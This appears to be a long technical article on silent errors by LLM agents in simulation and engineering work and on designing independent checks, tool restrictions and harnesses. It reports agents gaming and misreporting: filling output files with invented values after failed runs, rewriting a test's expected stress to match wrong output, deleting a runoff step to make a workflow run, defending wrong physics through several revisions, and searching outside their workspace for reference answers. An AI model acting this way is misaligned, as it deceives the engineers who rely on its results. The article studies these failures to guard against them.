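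The causes of the failures explain the difference. Free scripts mostly crashed on mismatched calendars, arrays of the wrong shape, bad file paths and faulty imports, all of which produce an error message. Most of their silent failures came from mistakes in units, averaging, weighting or the choice of method, which produce no message. As debugging cleared the crashes, the number of runs that failed mainly through averaging or weighting rose from 24 to 36, and the number with a wrong method or a missing step rose from 5 to 34. In ESFlow, the validated tools handle units and weighting, so a crash usually comes from a bad path or connection between tools, which the model can fix using the error message.

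More capable models also produced silent failures when they wrote free code. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three that did best with the tools, accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. With the tools, the same three succeeded in 83 of 84 runs at the first attempt and in all 84 after debugging.

All eight silent failures in the condition with the tools came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Most occurred because it entered "1985–1989" as the two years 1985 and 1989 instead of the whole period. These workflows were valid, so the loop did not change them. Debugging also caused three obvious failures with Claude Haiku 4.5, which got its water-balance workflow running by removing the step that subtracts runoff.

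The size of the gap between the two conditions should be interpreted with caution. The reference results came from workflows built with ESFlow's own tools, so a model that picked the right tools and parameters reproduced them exactly, while a model writing a free script had to arrive at the same conventions on its own. Some of the silent failures were also small. In one, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean, but its river basin averages were within 1–2% of the reference, which would be good enough for some purposes.

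Zhou and colleagues list other limits. Different prompts would change the failure rates for free code, and the tasks cover only land and river hydrology. No person took part in the loop, though a researcher might notice a wrong method while fixing a crash. Validated tools can also fail silently if the climate model changes its variable names or output format and nobody updates the tools. All six models now have successors, so the rates are less useful to a builder than the direction in which debugging changed the outcomes.

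### Why different models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model to repeat the analysis would not have caught many of these errors. In the gauge task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows into monthly ones, which flattens the extremes they then looked for. In another task, several models converted the units of the simulated evaporation but not those of the observations. Zhou and colleagues describe these errors as reasonable defaults that many models reach independently.

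A brief never states everything, and models tend to fill the gaps in similar ways. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. Where a paper left a detail open, the agents usually chose the most common option from their training instead of working out what suited that paper. One agent replaced an older paper's formulation of particle physics with the modern one, then mistook the paper's k for the modern parameter κ, which has a different meaning.

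*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that human developers wrote independently often failed on the same inputs, partly because the developers had read an ambiguous specification the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 48 programs written by agents. It counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the errors had been independent, and traced the faults to a few weak points in the specification. A majority vote among the programs still reduced the average number of failures significantly.

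Multiple-choice tests give a rough measure of how much models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

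High confidence does not reliably distinguish correct answers from errors that several models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions with high confidence, though the sample was only 46 questions.

A second check helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. In the earlier example, 30% of the agent's attempts are right, and the first check passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, so 32% of accepted work is wrong. Adding a second reviewer with the same pass rates lowers that share to 9% if its errors are independent of the first check's, but only to 27% if it passes 80% of the wrong answers that got through the first check.

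How much models' errors overlap depends on the subject. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to these judges, instead of a single call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA's science questions, the nine-call majority reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A builder who relies on a second model therefore has to measure how often it accepts the first model's errors.

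### A wrong value and wrong physics in one simulation

The ESFlow experiment graded finished runs, whereas *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, June 2026) traces errors through the development of a single simulation. A researcher with a background in electrical engineering but none in fluid mechanics or simulation used GPT and Claude to model the growth of graphene. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube and deposits a single layer of carbon on copper foil. The researcher built the model in six stages, from temperature alone to the full chemistry, and set a numerical test for each stage in advance.

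"Silent drift" is the paper's term for an unchecked value or assumption that carries over from stage to stage. In the third stage, the model built with GPT had gas entering the tube at 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s. A hand calculation gives the correct value by dividing the gas supply at the inlet's pressure and temperature, about 1,750 cm³ per second, by the tube's cross-section, 5.07 cm². The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, which may explain the error.

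The wrong velocity went undetected for 13 prompts, until the sixth stage. The third-stage test required the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed. That ratio is the same for any inlet speed, so the test could not detect the error.

A "false summit" is a simulation that converges and looks right but contains the wrong physics. Both assistants at first left gas density out of the equation for methane transport along the tube. The gas expands about fourfold as it heats up, and without the density term, part of that expansion appears as a gain or loss of methane. In one version, the methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value. On a plot, this looks like methane reacting at the copper surface, which the researcher was hoping to see. Running the model with the reaction switched off exposes the error, because the methane should then stay almost constant.

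The other false summit lasted longer because the assistant defended it. Claude's model of the surface chemistry went through three faulty revisions:

- The first left out the term that slows growth as the surface fills up, along with the hydrogen reaction that removes carbon.
- The second had a boundary condition with no effect, a fixed methane concentration where the local one belonged, and inconsistent units.
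- The third had the gas density formula upside down. Graphene covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second, about 200 times too fast.

Each time, Claude explained the result with the same argument about the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas moves. When the researcher questioned the half-second result in two further prompts, Claude first gave a more detailed version of the argument and then reframed it, but reached the same conclusion. The solver converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost perfectly. Only a manual audit of the equations and code found the faults.

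Instructions drawn from the published literature cut the prompts needed for the sixth stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, but they did not prevent errors that produce no error message. With those instructions in place, Claude still made its three faulty revisions, and GPT explained away a wrong result.

The study covers one researcher working on one problem. The same researcher classified the failures, with no independent reviewer, and the GPT version changed partway through. The study shows that an assistant can defend wrong physics through several revisions, but not how often that happens or whether GPT and Claude generally differ as they did here.

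### Signs of a silent failure

A reviewer who has only the output and the record of the run can still find reasons to suspect an error, starting with the run's history. A result that passed on the first attempt deserves more trust than one that passed after four crashes, as the arithmetic of easy and hard tasks shows. If the agent repaired a crash, the reviewer should compare the versions before and after the repair and look for a step that has disappeared, as the runoff subtraction did.

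Some numbers are suspicious because they are too uniform. In one of the free-code runs that Zhou and colleagues graded, five of six river basins had exactly the same rainfall, including the Amazon and the much drier Orange basin in southern Africa. In the graphene model, the methane concentration was the same at the tube's outlet as at its inlet, although the surface should have consumed methane. GPT called this physically reasonable, but the cause was a faulty density formula that had reduced the reaction to almost nothing.

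A rough hand calculation catches wrong magnitudes that don't show in a plot. It would have caught the inlet velocity, which was wrong by a factor of four, and the half-second growth time, which should have been on the order of 100 seconds. Relative tests, such as a ratio of two speeds or a mass balance, can pass when every value is wrong by the same factor.

The agent's explanations can also be a sign of these errors. If an agent explains an odd result without running a test that could disprove the explanation, the reviewer has no new evidence. The reviewer has more reason for suspicion if the agent repeats the explanation after a change to the model that should have affected it.

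When an agent produces a full set of results after a series of failed runs, it may have made them up. In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues saw the agent write a plausible simulation, run into errors or slow convergence, and then fill the output files from simple formulas or fixed values. In one case the simulation code existed, but the plotting scripts never used it. The best agent in that study, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced a paper. Newer models may make up results less often, but a reviewer can still check in a few minutes by tracing one plotted number back to the solver's own output file.

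Agreement on the main figures can also mislead. An agent in the same study simplified a calculation of atomic nuclei and got their sizes and total energies roughly right. But the energies of individual particles, which depend on the physics it left out, were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was half a million. Checking the quantity that a shortcut would change most can help reveal such errors.

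Finally, a report may lack a warning it should contain. If the brief leaves open whether deflection includes the permanent load, the agent should state in its report which loads it used and why. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether agents mention hidden problems in the data they prepare. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of them normally and 90% when its harness made it plan first and then review its answer. Task scores also rose, with planning accounting for 57% of that gain and the retry after the review for 6%. Asking for assumptions before the run may therefore work better than asking for a check at the end.

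An agent's warnings about one kind of problem are little evidence that it will catch others. Haiku missed a needed unit conversion in only 1 of 19 runs, but it missed a mismatch between a file's format and its documentation in 18 of 18.

Some silent failures show none of these signs. GPT-5's water-balance figure had the right layout, sensible differences between the basins and values within 1–2% of the reference. A reviewer could have found the error only by reading how the script weighted the coastal cells or by comparing its numbers with a previously verified result.

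## Building checks that do not share the agent's mistakes

LLM agents usually test their work before handing it over, but the test can contain the same mistake as the work. If an agent overlooks the permanent load on the beam and then calculates the expected deflection itself, it gets 20.3 mm both times and the test passes. A useful check takes its expected answer from a source other than the agent's own calculation.

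### How agents' own tests fail

In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues studied such tests with an extended version of FEM-Bench, a benchmark of finite element programming. Each of its 17 tasks specifies a Python function in detail, such as one that calculates how a thin plate bends or a solid block vibrates. The researchers compared each function's output with that of a reference program, on inputs the model had not seen. Fifteen models made five attempts at every task without running any code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, got 87.1% of its attempts right.

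Six of the models also did the tasks as agents that could run, test and revise their code. They worked in two harnesses: SimpleAgent, which only runs Python and accepts submissions, and OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with tools for editing files and browsing the web. In 1,020 attempts the agents submitted 926 programs, 249 of them wrong. The agent had run its own checks in all 249 of those attempts.

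To find out why those checks missed the errors, the researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs and defined six kinds of failure. Language models then labelled all 249 runs, often assigning more than one kind of failure to a run.

In 73.1% of the failed runs, the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program for a vibrating three-dimensional body only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. The program passed, then failed the researchers' test on a mesh of distorted elements.

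In 70.3% of the failed runs, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have. On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that the stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the model responded properly to rigid motion. It concluded that the formulation was right, but the program failed on distorted elements. Similar checks on the beam would also miss the error, because its two reactions are equal and its deflected shape is symmetric under any uniform load, including the wrong one. More than half of the failed runs combined generic checks with poor coverage.

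In 28.5% of cases, the tests shared an error with the program. For example, in a task about metal that hardens as it yields, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong meaning in both its program and its tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the researchers' five checks.

In 12.0%, the agent changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program. In another hardening task, Kimi K3 had written down a correct expected stress. When its program gave a different value, Kimi K3 replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the wrong output.

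In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed the program after testing it and did not test it again. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated permanent strain, and the new version produced a negative total, which is impossible. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which required the last run to finish without an error but did not compare the submitted code with the code that had run. A harness can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of the file that passed and rejecting any file that does not match it.

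In the remaining category, 4.4% of the failed runs, the test was too lenient to detect a meaningful error. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. A check on the IPE 220 beam can have the same flaw if the program works in metres, because the expected deflection is 0.029 m and a tolerance of 0.05 m would accept a result of zero.

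The percentages are approximate because the three judging models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model settled the rest. They also describe only the failures. Some agents whose tests covered equally little may have submitted correct programs, so the study does not show how much the error rate would have fallen with better coverage.

### Separating the tester from the coder

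A model that solves a problem well may still write poor tests for it. In a separate part of the study, Hamdi and colleagues asked the models to write tests and counted a test as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every deliberately faulty version assigned to it.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
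| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

On four of the 17 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. A builder who wants a model to write checks should therefore measure its tests directly.

The researchers then tried splitting the work between two agents built on different models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both received the task description, but the harness kept their conversations separate.

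1. The coder writes the function and may run it up to three times before it passes a candidate to the tester.
2. The tester receives a compiled version, which it can run but not read, and writes tests from the task description.
3. The tester sends back written feedback and the names of the failed tests. The coder does not receive the test files.
4. The coder revises the function, and the tester's accumulated tests run again on the new version.
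5. Only the tester can approve a submission, and only when all its tests pass.

These rules address several of the six failures. Because the tester cannot read the code, it is less likely to copy the code's assumptions. The coder cannot edit the tests to fit its program, but the tester can still rewrite or delete its own tests, so it could still adjust them to fit.

In one run, the task was to calculate the large deformation of a rubber-like solid. Fable's first program matched a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved every point on the solid's boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with the boundary, but one did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. The third version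 passed all 27 tests that Astra had built up, as well as the researchers' own evaluation.

The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded and the estimated chance that three attempts out of three succeed.

| Set-up | One attempt | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, without running code | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without running code | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, the best single agent | 84.7% | 78.8% |
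| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% |

The best pair beat the best single agent by 10 percentage points, but they used different models. Neither Fable nor Astra worked as a single agent in either harness, so the study cannot separate the effect of adding a tester from the effects of using stronger models or being able to run code. Fable got 74 of 85 attempts right without running anything and 75 of 85 with Astra as its tester. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing the two designs with the same computing budget.

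The testers accepted all 170 final submissions, including 16 that were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks that require the formulas for the Specht triangle, a type of plate element. Models working alone rarely got these formulas right, succeeding in four of 75 attempts at the shape-function task. A second model helps little when neither model knows the right formulation, so a builder also needs expected answers that do not come from a model.

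### How to build a check, in order

The steps below test the solver first, then the model the agent built, and finally the checks themselves. Ordinary software can run most of these steps after every revision.

Independent checks can start with known solutions. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the solver behind their design agents on ten standard cases. They compared its results for simple beams with textbook formulas and required an error below 1%. For continuous beams, trusses and frames, they mainly used separate models in ANSYS, a commercial program, and allowed an error of 2–3%. The solver has to pass all ten cases again after any change to its software.

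Test cases with known answers should use the same features as the real job, because a program that is right for a cube can still be wrong for a distorted mesh. The test harness also has to prevent the agent from accessing the answers. In early trials of FEM-Bench, some agents looked for the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers had to isolate them from it.

Next, test conservation and equilibrium. The European space standard for such models, ECSS's *Structural finite element models* (2008), requires the total load to equal the total reaction at the supports. It also includes a stricter test of the solution. Multiplying the stiffness matrix K by the computed displacements u should reproduce the applied forces F, so the analyst calculates the difference and compares the work it does with the work of the load:

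ε = uᵀ(Ku − F) / (½uᵀKu)

A typical maximum for ε is 10⁻⁸. In another test, the analyst moves the model by 1 m as a rigid body. This should store no energy, so more than about 0.001 joules suggests a hidden restraint.

The beam carries 10 kN/m over 6 m, so its two reactions should total 60 kN. In the model with the missing permanent load, they total 42 kN. A check that compares these reactions with the model's own load would pass despite the fault, because that load is also 42 kN. The harness should therefore calculate the expected total from the load schedule in the brief, without using any number that the agent wrote.

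The next check is to refine the mesh. ECSS recommends checking and documenting convergence for stress analysis. For example, three meshes of solid elements, each twice as fine as the last, might give deflections of 19.4, 20.6 and 20.9 mm for the IPE 240. The changes are 1.2 and 0.3 mm, so the second is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, further refinement will add about 0.1 mm, bringing the deflection to 21.0 mm. The beam formula gives 20.6 mm because it leaves out the small deflection due to shear. The under-loaded IPE 220 would converge just as well, so a mesh study would not reveal the load error.

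The model's inputs need a separate check against the brief. Before the run, a person lists the loads, supports, materials and dimensions in the brief, with the page or drawing each one comes from. After the agent has built its model, software reads the same items from the solver's input file and compares the two lists. Items missing from the model, like the 3 kN/m, are omissions, and any the agent added are assumptions that someone has to approve.

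*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns engineering drawings into simulations and has a partial version of this check. The system applies four levels of checks before the solver runs. The first covers the data format, the second whether the structure is adequately supported, and the third whether values such as stiffness are plausible. A beam with 7 kN/m would pass all three. The fourth goes back to the drawing and checks that every marked dimension appears in the model. A similar check for every load would find the omission.

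The agent that performs these checks can also misread the drawing. The system's output followed the required format in 90% of cases, but the system scored only 0.60 for detecting boundary conditions, which include the supports. A person should therefore confirm the supports.

Checks against the design code come after checks of input fidelity, because their results mean little if the loads are wrong. For each clause, the report should give the computed value, the limit and a reference to the text. The checker that Luo and colleagues built covers maximum stress, the slenderness of compressed truss members and deflection, with a deflection limit of span/250 for simply supported beams and span/300 for frames. The report should also list the clauses that the checker does not cover. Otherwise a reader may assume that a pass covers sideways buckling when nobody programmed that check.

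The last step is to test the checks with seeded faults, which are errors an engineer deliberately introduces into a model known to be right. A good check accepts the correct model and rejects the faulty ones, the same measure Hamdi and colleagues used for tests. The table shows such a test for the IPE 220, with three faults introduced one at a time.

| Check | No fault | Permanent load missing | Ends clamped | Stiffness ten times too high |
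|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions equal the load in the model | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Reactions total 60 kN, from the brief | accepts | rejects (42 kN) | accepts | accepts |
| Moments at the ends are zero | accepts | accepts | rejects (30 kNm) | accepts |
| Deflection settles as the mesh gets finer | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Deflection is 29.0 mm, by hand from the brief | accepts | rejects (20.3 mm) | rejects (5.8 mm) | rejects (2.9 mm) |
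| Deflection is at most 24 mm | rejects (29.0 mm) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The code check in the last row rightly rejects the correct model, because the IPE 220 is too small for the real load, but it accepts all three faulty models. The hand calculation catches every fault, but few real structures have a formula. Without the hand calculation, no check in the table would catch the stiffness error, and only comparing the material data with the brief would reveal it.

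Seeded faults should resemble the errors that agents make. The engineer can draw them from failed runs, earlier projects, and the climate study's silent failures, which involved units, averaging and missing steps. The engineer should also run the check on several correct models with different geometry, because a check that rejects correct work prompts the agent to make unnecessary repairs.

### When one checker drives the repair and grades the result

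Luo and colleagues put their checker inside a correction loop. One agent turns a written request into a structure, and another runs the finite element analysis and compares the results with the code limits. If the design breaks a limit, the harness reports the limit, the size of the violation and the direction in which the model should change the design. For example, it might report that the deflection is 21% too large and instruct the model to deepen the section or choose a stronger material. The loop ends when no violations remain or after ten rounds. A second stage then scores the compliant design for safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability. If the score is too low, the model proposes three alternatives.

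The researchers tested the system on 44 cases, covering three kinds of beam plus trusses and frames, mostly with the model DeepSeek V4. Without the loop, 56.8% of the designs met every limit in the checker, compared with 98.6% with the loop over ten runs of each case.

| Structure | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilevers | 100% | 100% |
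| Continuous beams | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 0% | 93.3% |

Adding more agents without the loop made no difference. A single prompt, one agent with tools and the full team of agents all reached 56.8%. In a separate test on nine cases, removing the repair stage lowered compliance from 100% to 71.1%. The feedback therefore helps the model meet these limits. About six of 440 runs still produced designs that failed. All were frames with faulty layouts, which resizing the members could not fix. The system marked them as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

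The same checker guides the repairs and grades the results, so the 98.6% compliance rate measures how often a model can pass that checker within ten rounds, not how often its designs are right. Luo and colleagues define the rate as the share of runs that end with an empty list of violations. The repair stage works from the same list and continues until it is empty, so a run can count as non-compliant only if it reaches the ten-round limit first.

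The stopping rule also weakens the evidence that the result does not depend on which language model is used. Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five cases. But any model that can follow an instruction to enlarge a section will tend to reach full compliance, even if it misread the request. The researchers report only that they found no detectable difference between the two models.

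An error that the checker cannot detect counts as a success. The checker assesses the structure as the agent described it, so it would find the IPE 220 with only 7 kN/m compliant. As a safeguard, the system shows the user the dimensions, supports and loads before the analysis and waits for confirmation. In the experiments, however, a script gave the default response at these points, so no person compared the inputs with the request.

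Luo and colleagues also report quantities that do not depend on their scoring formula, including the volume of material and the minimum safety factor. These come from the same analysis of the same inputs, so they cannot reveal a wrong load either. The loop cut the volume of material by 5.8% and lowered the average minimum safety factor from about 10.4 to 6.7. This saves money if the inputs are right, but it leaves less spare strength to absorb an error in them.

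Independent grading needs a second checker that never gives feedback to the agent. It should take the loads and supports from the brief and check clauses that the first checker omits. Stroebl and colleagues used larger test sets as the second checker for programs. For structural designs, an engineer could also review the results without knowing which system produced them. Luo and colleagues leave such a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

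### What standards require of the tool and its output

Verification standards for simulation apply to the simulation model regardless of who built it, so an agent's model would need the same evidence as an engineer's. For example, ECSS sets out the checks that a finite element model of a space structure must pass, and leaves the supplier and customer to agree on many of the limits.

Aviation also has rules for software development tools. In tool qualification, a developer shows that a tool is dependable enough to replace a step that people would otherwise perform or check. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, determines when a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify it. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, accepts this method in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

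Whether a software tool needs qualification depends largely on whether anyone checks its output independently. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper without official status, sets out the rule. A tool that could introduce an error needs no qualification if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. A tool that could only miss an error needs none if someone independently verifies its output and confirms the work the tool replaced. Compilers, which turn source code into a program a machine can run, usually need no qualification because developers test the resulting software.

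If nobody checks the output in this way, the required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. Level A software is the most critical, and TQL-1 is the most demanding qualification level.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its result also justifies dropping another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
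| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5, which requires no evidence of how the developer built the tool. The middle row is stricter for critical software because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that using one tool's result to justify dropping another check removes a layer, which calls for more confidence in the tool.

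By the same reasoning, an agent that writes solver input can introduce an error, so it belongs in the top row, where it would be hard to qualify. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, points out that AI output is probabilistic while qualification expects predictable behaviour. The slides conclude that a person has to stay involved until the standard changes.

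Checking every output independently avoids much of this difficulty. The agent can then remain unqualified, and the builder can concentrate on the checker, which is ordinary software that can miss errors but not introduce them. DO-330 includes a frequently asked question on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Tests that the agent wrote for itself would not be independent. The 2020 paper does not discuss whether a second language model would be, but models' errors overlap, which is a reason not to rely on a second model as the only checker.

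Regulators are extending the principle to AI. In a 2026 discussion paper on AI in aviation, EASA proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Tools whose output is relied on in safety-related work without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. More specific rules are in preparation. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026.

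These aviation rules do not bind structural engineers, but Pothon notes that DO-330 is written so that other fields can adopt it, provided they set their own criteria for which tools need qualification. A structural firm could, for example, require independent checks of loads and supports for every agent-built model and qualify only the software that performs those checks.

EASA expects a developer to analyse the effect of any change to a qualified tool or its operating environment. For an agent workflow, such changes would include a new version of the language model, the solver or the checker. Rerunning the tests with known solutions and seeded faults after each change is a practical way to find out whether the checks still work.

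## Restricting what the agent may decide and change

Checks find errors after the agent has made them. A builder can also prevent some errors by limiting which decisions the model makes and what it may change. Tighter limits prevent more errors but reduce the range of tasks the agent can do.

### Four levels of freedom

The least restrictive arrangement is free code, where the model writes whatever program it thinks the task needs. It can attempt almost any problem, and the harness blocks only what it checks for. Zhang and colleagues, whose system turns drawings into simulations, analyse the structure of each generated script before running it in an isolated directory. This catches malformed scripts and protects other files, but a well-formed script can still solve the wrong problem. Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language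 Models*, let a coding agent revise its program until it passed a validation function that tested only whether the code ran. The syntax improved, but the loop could not fix the deeper errors that made the simulations inaccurate.

With typed tools, the model can only call functions from a list, and the harness checks the type, unit and range of every argument. A beam tool might accept only section names from the IPE table and look up the stiffness values itself, which would prevent mix-ups between cm⁴ and mm⁴. However, someone has to write each tool, and the agent cannot do an analysis that no tool covers. A permitted but wrong value, such as 7 kN/m, would still pass the checks, and so would a valid call made at the wrong time.

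A builder can also restrict how steps fit together by letting the model assemble workflows only from validated parts. *AutoB2G* (2026) describes a system that builds simulations of buildings and power grids from existing modules. A validator reports missing or misordered modules, and the model revises its selection. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026), every part has typed inputs and outputs, and software tests the whole workflow against twelve structural rules. The agent can only do what the catalogue of parts supports. *CURATE* (2026) relaxes this restriction by letting an agent write modules that its catalogue lacks, but the new modules lack the track record of the old ones. Wrong settings still pass in all these systems. For example, a model using ESFlow's validated tools entered a five-year period as two separate years.

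The tightest arrangement is a fixed procedure in which the model fills in a form and ordinary code does the rest. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) applies this to scientific computing, and Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026), in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, apply it to finite element analysis. Upadhyay and Reinhart's software sends the completed form to one of five human-written solver templates, which cover elasticity, rubber-like materials, plasticity, heat and fracture. The templates matched reference solutions to within 1% on smooth problems and about 5% on harder ones. The model never writes solver code, so any other kind of physics would need a new template. It does write geometry code for unusual shapes, which worked in 9 of 10 cases.

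A fixed procedure can still receive the wrong inputs. Upadhyay and Reinhart tested the form-filling step on 15 prompts. Nine produced a valid form at the first attempt, and all 15 did after the model received error messages and tried again. But three of the prompts were deliberately invalid, and the loop turned them into valid forms instead of refusing them. The system also fills some gaps with defaults. If a user asks for an "aerospace bracket" without naming a material, it may choose the aluminium alloy 7075-T6, and it records that choice in the form, where a reader can find it.

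The table shows how the four arrangements apply to the beam, assuming that the tools themselves are correct and that the rules for connecting parts require a deflection check.

| Error | Free code | Typed tools | Validated parts | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deflection formula | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Deflection check left out | possible | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
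| Ends clamped | possible | possible | possible | ruled out if the procedure covers only simple supports |
| Permanent load missing | possible | possible | possible | possible |

A system can also mix these arrangements. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) screened the machine instructions for 200 3D-printed parts. One model extracted the print settings, a second extracted recommended ranges from manuals, and ordinary code calculated how far each setting fell outside its range. A third model then decided whether the part would have a defect. The system was 87.5% accurate, compared with 59.5% for the best single model doing the whole job. Most of its errors were false alarms.

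### The GEOS carbon-storage harness

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, measured what happens as code takes over more of the work. They built a harness around GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground fluid flow and rock deformation, and used it to simulate storing carbon dioxide in rock. GEOS reads an input file called a deck, which can draw on about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes. The harness divides the work as follows.

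| Stage | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Finding examples | Searches for similar decks if the automatic search finds only weak matches | Retrieves and ranks similar decks, and collects current documentation |
| Mesh and deck | Chooses how to build the geometry and writes the parts that no rule covers | Sizes the mesh, converts units, assigns materials to regions and builds the parts that rules cover |
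| Physical set-up | Extracts the requested values | Calculates initial conditions and well controls, and compares the set-up with the request |
| Repair | Diagnoses a failure and proposes an edit if no standard correction applies | Applies standard corrections, checks edits and enforces retry limits |
| Running and results | May write a summary | Runs GEOS, extracts the numbers and applies the checks |

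The harness accepts a simulation only if it runs to the end and the answer to five questions is yes:

1. Does the deck have a structure that GEOS accepts?
2. Are its values physically possible and compatible with one another? For example, solid density must be positive.
3. Does the set-up match the request, including the injection rate and stopping time?
4. Does the computed behaviour obey the relevant physics? For example, the increase in stored carbon dioxide should equal the mass injected.
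5. Do the saved results cover what the user asked for, and do they agree with any reference solution the user specified?

A warning or missing data on a required check also prevents acceptance.

An error during development shows why the third and fourth questions must be separate. The request was to inject 2 kg/s for 1,460 days and then monitor the site without injection until day 3,650. The model's decks injected 5 or 10 kg/s and never stopped. The physics check still passed, because the stored mass matched the injected mass. That check had the same weakness as comparing a beam's reactions with the load in the agent's own model.

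The main experiment had 80 attempts on two flow problems. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide rises through rock. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide while another extracts fluid. The researchers started with the model alone and added three kinds of help in turn. Grounding gives the model documentation, working decks and instructions. Normalisation is code that corrects faulty references, missing declarations and units. Synthesis is code that calculates the initial conditions and well controls from the values the model extracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the decks, and the harness made no repairs after a failed run.

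| Configuration | Structurally valid decks | Accepted, plume | Accepted, two wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding and normalisation | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding, normalisation and synthesis | 20/20 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

With grounding, the model wrote decks in the right form but still got the physics wrong. In the third configuration, all ten plume decks had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well decks broke the requested relationship between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth failed a pressure limit before the simulation began.

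When the researchers applied synthesis without normalisation to 20 saved decks, the harness accepted 9. When they applied both, it accepted all 20. Normalisation shows no benefit in the table only because the decks tested there still lacked correct physics.

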